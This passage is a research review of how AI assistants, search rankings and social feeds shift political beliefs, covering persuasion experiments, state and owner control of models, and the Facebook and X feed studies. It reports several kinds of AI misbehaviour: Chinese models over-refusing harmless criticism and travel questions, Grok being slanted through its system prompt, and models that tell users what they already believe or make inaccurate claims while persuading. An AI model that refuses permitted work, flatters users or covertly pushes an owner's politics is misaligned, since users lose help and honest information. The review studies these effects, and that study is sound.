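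The order's stated aim is to stop ideology from distorting AI systems' answers. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market, so it has a much narrower reach than China's rules.

Critics see the order as an attempt to favour one side. Ball and Hackemann write that the Trump administration has pressed technology companies to align their models with the president's agenda, for instance by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order's wording supports their suspicion, because DEI is the only "ideological dogma" it names, and it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump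 signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Read literally, the neutrality rule would also bar a model that its developer had secretly biased towards Trump's views, but agencies that answer to the president decide whether a model complies.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. Its version of the neutrality rule no longer mentions DEI. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained the model, and must let their staff report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and details of any changes to comply with another government's regulations, but they should avoid demanding a model's weights. The guidance expires after two years unless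 OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) objects in the legal publication Lawfare that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. These weaknesses would make it harder for the government to impose a political slant as well as to prevent one.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for many federal agencies, has been slower still. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 again named DEI as a dogma that AI systems must not favour (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026). The agency published a revised version in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). This version still required suppliers to follow the "unbiased AI principles" but exempted language models embedded in common commercial products (Crowell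 & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The public could comment on the revision until 3 August 2026, more than a year after Trump signed the order.

Purchasing rules could still affect the assistants that the public uses. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public might prefer to adjust it once for everyone. It could also write a separate system prompt for government customers, and the public would then notice no difference. It isn't clear how much the order has changed any model's answers.

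### What owners can do

The owner of an AI company can change its assistant without a law or a contract. According to Ball and Hackemann, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary gender, and Grok's tone changed soon afterwards. Musk's control was limited, since Grok had already given users answers that contradicted him, but he could then have it altered.

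In 2025 Grok also began promoting the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide. Ball and Hackemann consider this a deliberate change to serve Musk's politics, while xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Whoever was responsible, a few lines of standing instructions were enough to change what Grok told people, without retraining.

An owner's views may also shape a model less directly. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different parts of the world take different ideological positions. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the influence of developers' choices and surroundings. But a difference between countries doesn't show that any owner ordered it. Developers choose the training text, write the guidelines and select the people who rate a model's answers, and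 their views can influence the model at each step without anyone intending it. The training text may also reflect the politics of the country it comes from, whatever the developer thinks.

A government that builds its own model has an owner's powers as well as a regulator's. Ball and Hackemann cite reports from Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran of state intervention in AI systems or attempts to build models that follow the government's line.

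### What limits this control

Developers find it hard to restrict only what a government wants restricted. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of requests for writing that criticised a government but didn't try to organise people. The researchers also asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. The three models that were willing to classify all of them recognised 95% of the time that such criticism didn't involve organising people, so mistaking criticism for organising doesn't explain the refusals.

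Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may build assistants that refuse too often because the authorities are more likely to punish a forbidden answer than an unnecessary refusal. The unnecessary refusals could also come from the training text, or from caution learned in training on other kinds of harm. They make an assistant less useful. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

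Over-refusal may also deprive the government of information. Autocrats often tolerate some criticism because it reveals corrupt officials and failing policies before people start protesting. A citizen whose assistant won't help write a complaint may never send one. The government could recover part of this information if the company told it what users had asked.

The risk of exposure also limits what governments and owners can change. A refusal can show users that a subject is sensitive, and an assistant that suddenly starts promoting its owner's cause attracts attention, as Grok did. People may then trust the assistant less, as Beetham would expect with an official source. But only the person who asked sees a refusal, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts. Evasive answers and invented facts are even harder to notice. Pan and Xu expect that politically informed people will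 often ask sensitive questions just to test the system and will learn little new. People who know less and want a factual explanation are more likely to be misled and less likely to realise it.

Users who distrust a domestic assistant might switch to a foreign one, but China made this harder when it began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Even without a block, many people might not switch for political information, since free access alone led few of the students in Chen and Yang's experiment to read foreign news. Unlike a foreign newspaper, though, an assistant can also help people with their work and studies. If a foreign assistant were better at those tasks, people might adopt it for them and come across its political answers later.

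A slanted answer may also conflict with other things the model has learned. In the hypothetical country with falling wages, the developer has told the assistant to blame world prices, and a user who asks about the government's record gets that explanation. But if the user asks for a table of wages in neighbouring countries, the assistant may produce accurate figures that show wages rising there. The developer can write an instruction for each such question, but users can always ask one that the instructions don't cover. Removing the neighbours' wages from the pretraining text would be more thorough, but the developer would have to train a new model, which would be worse at ordinary questions about economics.

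## How much do AI assistants change political beliefs, and for how long?

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that, before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some voters asked chatbots to research their ballots and to help them decide how to vote. Whoever controls an assistant can influence voters through it only if those voters ask it about politics and believe its answers. Surveys measure how many people ask, and experiments measure how much the answers change their beliefs. This evidence concerns the second link in the chain, from what AI systems say to what people believe.

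### Who asks, and whom they ask

About 10% of people worldwide used AI chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reported no rise in Britain or the United States.

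Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for news or election information vary with the wording of the question. In August 2025, 9% of adults said they often or sometimes got news from chatbots and 75% said they never did, according to the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Six months later, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 13% used chatbots to get news. In a caucusai poll reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of American voters expected to ask chatbots about that year's election.

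Survey questions about news miss much of people's exposure to political content from AI, because someone who asks why rents have gone up may get a political answer without thinking of it as news. Gottfried and colleagues also found that about four in ten American adults search for information with chatbots, and that six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

Records of real conversations suggest that politics is a small part of what people discuss with AI assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Most users in these political conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. The conversations came from people who had agreed to release them or had shared them publicly, so they may not be typical. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT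 users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If only 1% were political, that would still be 180 million a week.

The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news in general. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them. Part of this gap between users and the public must arise because people who already trust chatbots are more willing to try them.

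A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not very free. An assistant could therefore affect which other sources people believe, as well as what they think about a particular event. Many users don't check the answers. In the 27 countries and territories where the institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

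A few companies provide most of the answers people get from AI assistants. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, while one in ten or fewer use Grok or Claude. A change to ChatGPT can reach more people than most newspapers do.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for a particular position. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasion effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group that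 had no such conversation.

Participants had to exchange only two rounds of messages to be paid, but on average they continued for seven rounds and nine minutes. The most persuasive commercial model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved participants by 11.8 points. A conversation with an earlier GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word argument written by the same model.

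Smaller studies had found less benefit from conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, so they could more easily detect a difference of three points.

They also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

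| Change to the model or its instructions | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

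Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions increased it by as much as 27%, so an owner could make an assistant more persuasive without building a larger model. The 3.5-point gain came from a product update, which suggests that a company can make its assistant much more persuasive even without meaning to.

The draft-picking method used a second model that the researchers had trained to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the method raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A regime's opponents could also use such a model, since it is small and free to download. The regime's main advantage would then be that people already use its assistant.

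The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better, so a government that wants a persuasive assistant may not need to make it lie. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Rand points out that even accurate claims can mislead by omission.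 The assistant in the hypothetical country does this when it leaves out the neighbours' wages.

### Conversations about elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 American presidential election. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate hardly changed their preference. Likely voters for the other candidate moved about 1.5 to 4 points towards the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale, but two accounts of the study disagree about which side moved further. According to Waldron, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points and likely Harris voters moved 1.5. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives 2.3 points for Trump voters and almost four for Harris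 voters.

Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". Few people changed how they planned to vote. The chatbots raised the share who said they would vote for Harris by about 2 percentage points, and the share who said they would vote for Trump by about 1.4. They also made each candidate's existing supporters 2 to 3 points more likely to say they would vote. An assistant that converts few opponents might still help a government by getting its supporters to the polls.

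The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where opposing voters moved by about 10 points. The American candidates were exceptionally well known, which may explain part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that voters are easier to persuade about less familiar candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a chatbot discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs also moved opinion by 10 points or more.

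Facts also mattered in Canada, where a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his vote by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid them.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. They still changed their minds somewhat, although Beetham argues that people discount messages from a source with an obvious purpose. In another experiment, which Waldron describes, AI arguments reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought a human expert had written the arguments. So the arguments themselves seem to persuade people, without any special trust in machines. If so, an assistant's apparent independence may matter less than the first section of this report suggested, though neither experiment tested how people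 respond to an assistant they know their government controls.

### Compared with campaign advertisements

Political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. But comparing that figure with an AI experiment's results can mislead, because the studies recruited different people and asked different questions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with political advertising within one experiment for the first of two issues.

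In August 2025, researchers showed some participants a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the subject with one of four AI models. Compared with a group that saw nothing political, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the AI conversations raised it by 20.3. On a second issue, the AI conversations raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. The video on that issue appeared blank because of a fault in the survey, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points.

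These figures look larger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues partly because they instead count people who moved from opposition or indifference to support. Someone near the middle of a scale can make that move by changing their mind only slightly.

The AI models had more opportunity to persuade than the video. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words. The experiment shows each format's effect as people would normally encounter it, but it doesn't show that a model argues better than a person given the same amount of time.

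A second study that November tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies had 19,145 participants in all, and across them the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. In the first study, Chen and colleagues found that telling models to use information slightly increased the effect of three models but reduced that of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7, so an instruction that makes one assistant more persuasive may make another less so.

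### How much remains after a month

Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation, when any effect is probably largest. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of their participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of the change in Americans' candidate preferences lasted more than a month. About 16% of participants did not return for the follow-up. If all of them had gone back to their original views, the estimate would be 25%.

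This estimate comes from tracking individuals. People whose preferences had moved further just after the conversation were, on average, still further from their starting point a month later. A simpler comparison, between everyone who talked to the Harris chatbot and everyone who talked to the Trump chatbot, suggests that 26% of the effect remained, but it is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero.

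The simple comparison often misses real effects. In the researchers' simulations, it detected a lasting effect 41% of the time, while the method that follows individuals detected one 85% of the time. But following individuals gives up some of the protection of random assignment. A Trump voter who was already wavering might respond more to the chatbot and also drift towards Harris over the next month for other reasons. Lin and colleagues consider such confounding unlikely because they took the first two measurements only minutes apart. Hackenburg and colleagues' result makes it more credible that about a third of the effect lasts for a month. Neither study shows what happens after that.

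### Slant that nobody asked for

Most people who use an assistant are not looking for a political argument. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, suggested to Science News that someone might ask about a dish for dinner and learn that it is a candidate's favourite. An assistant could also slant an answer about economics or history that the user assumes is neutral.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant that was set to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences. These people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. They may have found the suggested arguments convincing, or they may have come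 to believe what they had written, as Ferrara's account of self-justification would predict.

In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates' policies with ordinary commercial models, which had no instructions to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers compared the same voters before and after the conversation, so some of the change might have come simply from thinking about the candidates.

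*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a control group. People worked on political tasks, such as dividing a city's budget, with help from a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Those who used a biased model tended to move towards its position, even when they supported the other party. People who knew more about AI moved less. Fisher told *Science News* that knowing a chatbot makes mistakes might protect people from its influence.

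Ordinary assistants don't push everyone in the same direction. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between scripted users and systems from six developers. The users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users on both sides, while Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, most systems took the same position regardless of the user's politics.

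An assistant that agrees with its users will tend to confirm what they already believe. In the hypothetical country, such an assistant would reassure the governing party's supporters and encourage its critics, so average opinion might not change. The party could instead have the developer make the assistant agree only with supporters. A researcher who tested the assistant without stating any political views might miss this. Timoneda found a similar change between two versions of Grok. The newer version still agreed with conservatives about abortion but no longer agreed with liberals, and a measure of its average position would not have shown the difference.

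### From one conversation to a whole population

Suppose a conversation moves a person by 3.9 points, a third of the change lasts for a month, and a fifth of the public has such a conversation. The average opinion then changes by

3.9 × 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.26 points

on a 100-point scale. Even this may be too high, because the 3.9 points apply only to opponents. If half of the people reached already agreed with the assistant and did not move, the figure would be 0.13.

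Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Immediate shift | Share that lasts a month | Share of the public reached | Change in average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 25% | 10% | 0.04 points |
| 3.9 points | 33% | 20% | 0.26 points |
| 10 points | 40% | 20% | 0.8 points |
| 10 points | 40% | 60% | 2.4 points |

The last row uses the share of Americans who read AI search summaries. That figure is probably too high, because a summary is not a conversation and few summaries are about politics.

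Repetition could matter more than any of these assumptions. Suppose the same people have a similar conversation every month, and each one moves them by a further 3.9 points. If every effect keeps shrinking to a third of its size each month, the total soon levels off at about 5.9 points just after each conversation and 2 points just before the next. The public's average opinion then changes by between 0.4 and 1.2 points. But if the third that survives the first month never fades, each conversation adds 1.3 lasting points. After a year those people have moved by 15.6 points, and the public average by 3.1.

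The true effect is probably well below the second figure, because models persuade people largely by telling them things they didn't know, and an assistant would have fewer new things to tell them by the twelfth conversation. The calculation still shows why a one-month follow-up cannot establish how much a slanted assistant would change people's beliefs over several years.

A rival assistant would reduce the effect. If a quarter of the people reached used an assistant that argued just as well for the other side, the original 0.26 points would fall to 0.13, and if half did, it would fall to zero. In an election campaign, each side can pay for its own persuasion, and much of it cancels out. A government that licenses assistants can prevent this by keeping rivals out, as China has done with ChatGPT.

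### The case for doubt

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. The internet already contains far more misinformation than people read, so producing more should have little effect unless people want it. Propagandists could already make convincing material without AI, and there was little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive. Mercier also argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people check what they hear against what they already believe and that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail.

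Some of the newer evidence supports them. Tailoring added only 0.4 points in the British experiment. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on the two large studies, describes AI as persuasive, "although not extraordinarily". According to the Reuters Institute, 19% of people who are extremely interested in news get it from chatbots, compared with 7% of those with little interest. The opinions of the extremely interested may be harder to change.

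The experiments probably also overstate how much assistants change people's beliefs in everyday life. Researchers paid people to take part, and nothing else competed for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because people may be least willing to have the long, detailed conversations that persuade them most. Outside an experiment, people can also ignore the assistant, close it or hear the other side from a friend.

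The argument about demand is weaker for assistants that a regime controls. Few people want propaganda, but many choose an assistant for help with homework, taxes and work, and get its politics as well. East Germans watched West German television mainly for entertainment, yet it affected what they thought of their government. The studies by Potter, Jakesch and Fisher and their colleagues also found that opinions can change when nobody has sought a debate. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether such effects build up with daily use or whether users learn to discount a familiar slant.

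Sceptics and their critics also have different outcomes in mind. A quarter-point shift is small compared with the effect of a recession, and no regime facing widespread discontent could rely on it, but it could decide a very close election.

### Candidates, policies and systems of rule

These experiments mostly measured opinions about candidates and policies. Someone can change their mind about the minimum wage without changing their view of whether parliament has the right to set it. Beliefs about legitimacy, like that view of parliament, may be harder or easier to change than opinions about candidates and policies.

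People's belief in the legitimacy of their political system may be harder to change because they have lived under that system for years. If conversations about the American candidates moved voters less because everyone already knew the candidates, conversations about institutions that people deal with every week should also have less effect. Conformity and self-justification also support belief in the system, and a conversation with an assistant doesn't remove them.

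Beliefs about alternatives to the current political order may be easier to change because people know much less about them, so an assistant has more to tell them. Cantoni and colleagues found that Chinese textbooks changed beliefs of this kind, but students had three years of lessons, while the AI experiments lasted only a few minutes.

How far the AI results apply depends on whether an assistant is trying to change citizens' factual beliefs or the standard by which they judge governments. In the hypothetical country, the assistant's explanation that world prices caused the fall in wages is a factual claim, much like those in the experiments, and citizens can accept it while still judging governments by income. Persuading them to abandon that standard would be a different task, and results about candidates and policies provide little evidence of how well an assistant could do it.

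A direct test could follow the design of Chen and Yang's firewall experiment. Researchers would give randomly chosen people free access to one of two assistants for a year, one slanted towards the government, and compare the two groups' trust in courts, elections and officials. A version with DeepSeek and an American assistant could show whether the slant that audits have found in DeepSeek changes what foreigners think of China. That comparison would reveal little about Chinese citizens, who encounter the official account in many other places. In an autocracy, researchers would also need to measure something people do, such as applying to emigrate.

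## Do search rankings and social media feeds change political attitudes?

Search engines and social media feeds choose and order what other people have written, whereas an assistant writes an answer. In the hypothetical country, a platform whose owner favours the governing party could place posts about new factories near the top of the feed and posts about wages abroad far down. Every post might be accurate, and users would meet no refusals. To find out what they were missing, they would have to scroll for a long time or compare their feed with someone else's.

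Few people look far down the search results. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites figures showing that 62.3% of clicks went to the first three results and 88.6% to the first page. A social media feed also reaches people who haven't searched for anything. It could therefore introduce or withhold subjects that people haven't thought to look up, as the students in Chen and Yang's experiment never thought to look for foreign news.

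### Experiments with search rankings

The claim that search rankings can swing elections goes back to experiments that the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in a past Australian election. Most participants knew little about either one. They then used a mock search engine for about five minutes on average and chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but one group saw the pages favouring Gillard at the top, another saw those favouring Abbott, and a control group saw a mixture.

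In Epstein and Robertson's experiment, the number of people choosing the candidate favoured by a biased search ranking rose by 37.1%. More than nine in ten showed no sign of noticing the bias. Those who did notice it shifted slightly more towards that candidate than the others did, although there were only 120 of them. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust the order of search results so much that they take a biased ranking as a sign of the better candidate.

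In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that the 37.1% figure exaggerates the effect. It measures the increase relative to the people who already supported the favoured candidate, and it combines two groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions, whereas a real search engine would favour only one side. Measured against everyone in each group, Gillard gained 25 percentage points when the rankings favoured her, and Abbott gained 13 when they favoured him. Gillard also gained 6 points in the control group, so reading about the candidates helped her regardless of the order. After adjusting for that gain, each biased ranking moved the vote by 18 or 19 points. This is still a large effect, but the participants knew little about either candidate.

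Epstein and Robertson also tested 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 national election. These voters knew the three main candidates well, and the number supporting the candidate favoured by the rankings rose by only 10.6%. Zweig calculates that this was a gain of 2 to 4% of all participants. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from what people read rather than the order in which it was ranked.

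Two larger numbers from this research have circulated widely. Epstein and Robertson's claim that rankings can shift undecided voters by 20% or more comes from the Indian experiment, after they excluded people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The other, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the American sample. Zweig points out that researchers who test enough subgroups will find a large effect in one of them by chance.

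When Epstein and colleagues repeated the original American study with the candidates in Britain's 2015 election, they got almost the same result, 39.0%. A banner warning that the results were biased reduced the figure to 22.1%. Labelling each result as well reduced it to 13.8%, and alternating results from the two sides removed the effect. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found increases of 17.8% to 30.9% among people without strong opinions on three subjects unrelated to elections. On artificial intelligence, an increase of 25% meant 31 more people out of 246.

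In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, an independent team, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), found that the order of search results alone made no difference to how much people changed their opinions. They showed people with mild opinions ten results on a disputed question, such as whether zoos should exist. Half supported each side, and the team varied how far the order favoured one of them. Most participants changed their opinions somewhat after reading the results.

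Epstein's biased rankings filled the first pages with results favouring one side, so people who stopped there read mostly that side. Draws and colleagues found signs, in an analysis they had not planned, that people adopt whichever view is more common among the pages they open. If that is correct, rankings persuade mainly by determining what people read. A government would then gain little by getting its own site to the top of a balanced page of results, and much more by pushing its critics off the page.

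### State influence and AI summaries

A government with power over a search engine can have its critics left out of the results. Since 2017, Russian law has made large news aggregators liable for items they display from unregistered media. This gave Yandex, the country's leading search company, a reason to drop unregistered outlets from its headlines. In 2022 Yandex sold its news service to VK, a company with close ties to the state. Baidu, China's best-known search engine, must omit results that the authorities forbid. These cases are evidence that governments can influence what people see. Experiments on mock search engines with American and Indian volunteers can't show how much these arrangements have changed what Russians or Chinese people believe.

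Competition is also weaker in search than in advertising. Epstein and Li note that a single search engine handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China. A candidate can answer an opponent's advertisement with another, but would have no comparable way to reply if that search engine favoured the opponent. Search results also disappear once the user has seen them, so an investigator may have no record of what voters saw before an election.

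AI summaries above search results select information and put it into words. In Epstein's experiment, alternating results from two sides removed the effect, but this would not help a reader who stopped at the summary, so the summary itself would have to represent both sides.

Evidence on how these summaries affect political beliefs is still indirect. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes experiments on an earlier feature, the answer box, which gives a direct answer above the list of results. The researchers tested whether a box favouring one candidate adds to the effect of a biased ranking. Other research suggests that a highlighted extract can shift opinions even when the ranking is not biased. The short written argument that Hackenburg and colleagues tested may be a closer comparison. It persuaded readers, but the researchers had asked a model to write it for that purpose, while most summaries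 are short, factual and not about politics.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Recommender systems are harder to study than search rankings because the companies that run them control the data. For the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics run experiments on real users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithmic feed of a randomly chosen group with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises this experiment and three related ones:

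| Change | What happened to people's use or exposure |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed for three months | They spent less time on both platforms. On Facebook, untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | They saw less political news and fewer untrustworthy sources |
| Fewer Facebook posts from politically like-minded sources, for three months | They saw about a third less from such sources, but little of the replacement came from the other side |
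| No Facebook or no Instagram for six weeks before the election | Those who left Facebook knew slightly less about recent news |

None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation. Small samples probably don't explain this, since the last experiment involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. It was precise enough to rule out a change in turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

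Several things could explain the lack of effect. Links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook, so even a large change to the feed made little difference to what they learned about politics. People with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends who used the algorithmic feed. Three months may also have been too short to change attitudes, particularly during a campaign in which most voters already had firm views.

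There is also a dispute about whether the experiment's timing affected its results. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% around that time. They can't say exactly how much of the fall the changes caused, partly because the dates don't match perfectly and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

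This objection mainly concerns what people saw, but it also weakens the finding about attitudes. For part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, so their result is weaker evidence about the algorithm Meta normally used. Meta's changes to the algorithm also show how quickly a platform's owner can alter what its users across a country read. The public still doesn't know when most of the changes took effect, and according to some employees, Meta reversed them because it wanted to grow.

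### X in 2023

X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's cooperation. They paid active American users to use one feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

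| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who kept their old setting. All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

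In Gauthier and colleagues' study, switching the algorithm on made opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative across all the policy and current events questions combined. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. Three years of new politics textbooks moved Chinese students' opinions about as much as this overall shift, although views of current events are probably easier to change than views of a political system.

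The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, and posts from political activists partly replaced them.

Elon Musk owned X at the time, but the study doesn't show that he ordered any of this. Earlier research had found that the platform's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. The algorithm may have picked posts that provoke a reaction, since posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes. The effect also didn't favour the American government of the day, which was Democratic and supported Ukraine. A recommender system can undermine a government as well as protect it, depending on what its owner wants or what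 its users click on.

### Why switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and off to the accounts people follow. An algorithmic feed shows users posts from strangers, and users start following some of those strangers. If they later return to a chronological feed, they still see posts from these accounts because it shows posts from everyone they follow.

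The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

But the people who switched the algorithm off may never have been susceptible to it. Users who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for serious news. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, but the groups could still differ in personality or other ways the survey missed. About three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison, so a shortage of participants does not explain the contrast.

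If the explanation is right, the 2020 Facebook experiment could not have detected most of the algorithm's effect. Participants had used the algorithm before the study began, and they kept their friends, groups and pages when researchers turned it off. The algorithm could therefore have changed attitudes considerably when it was introduced, even if removing it changed nothing. Nobody has shown that this happened on Facebook, though. Paying people to leave Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed, had little effect in 2020, but a similar experiment in 2018 did reduce polarisation.

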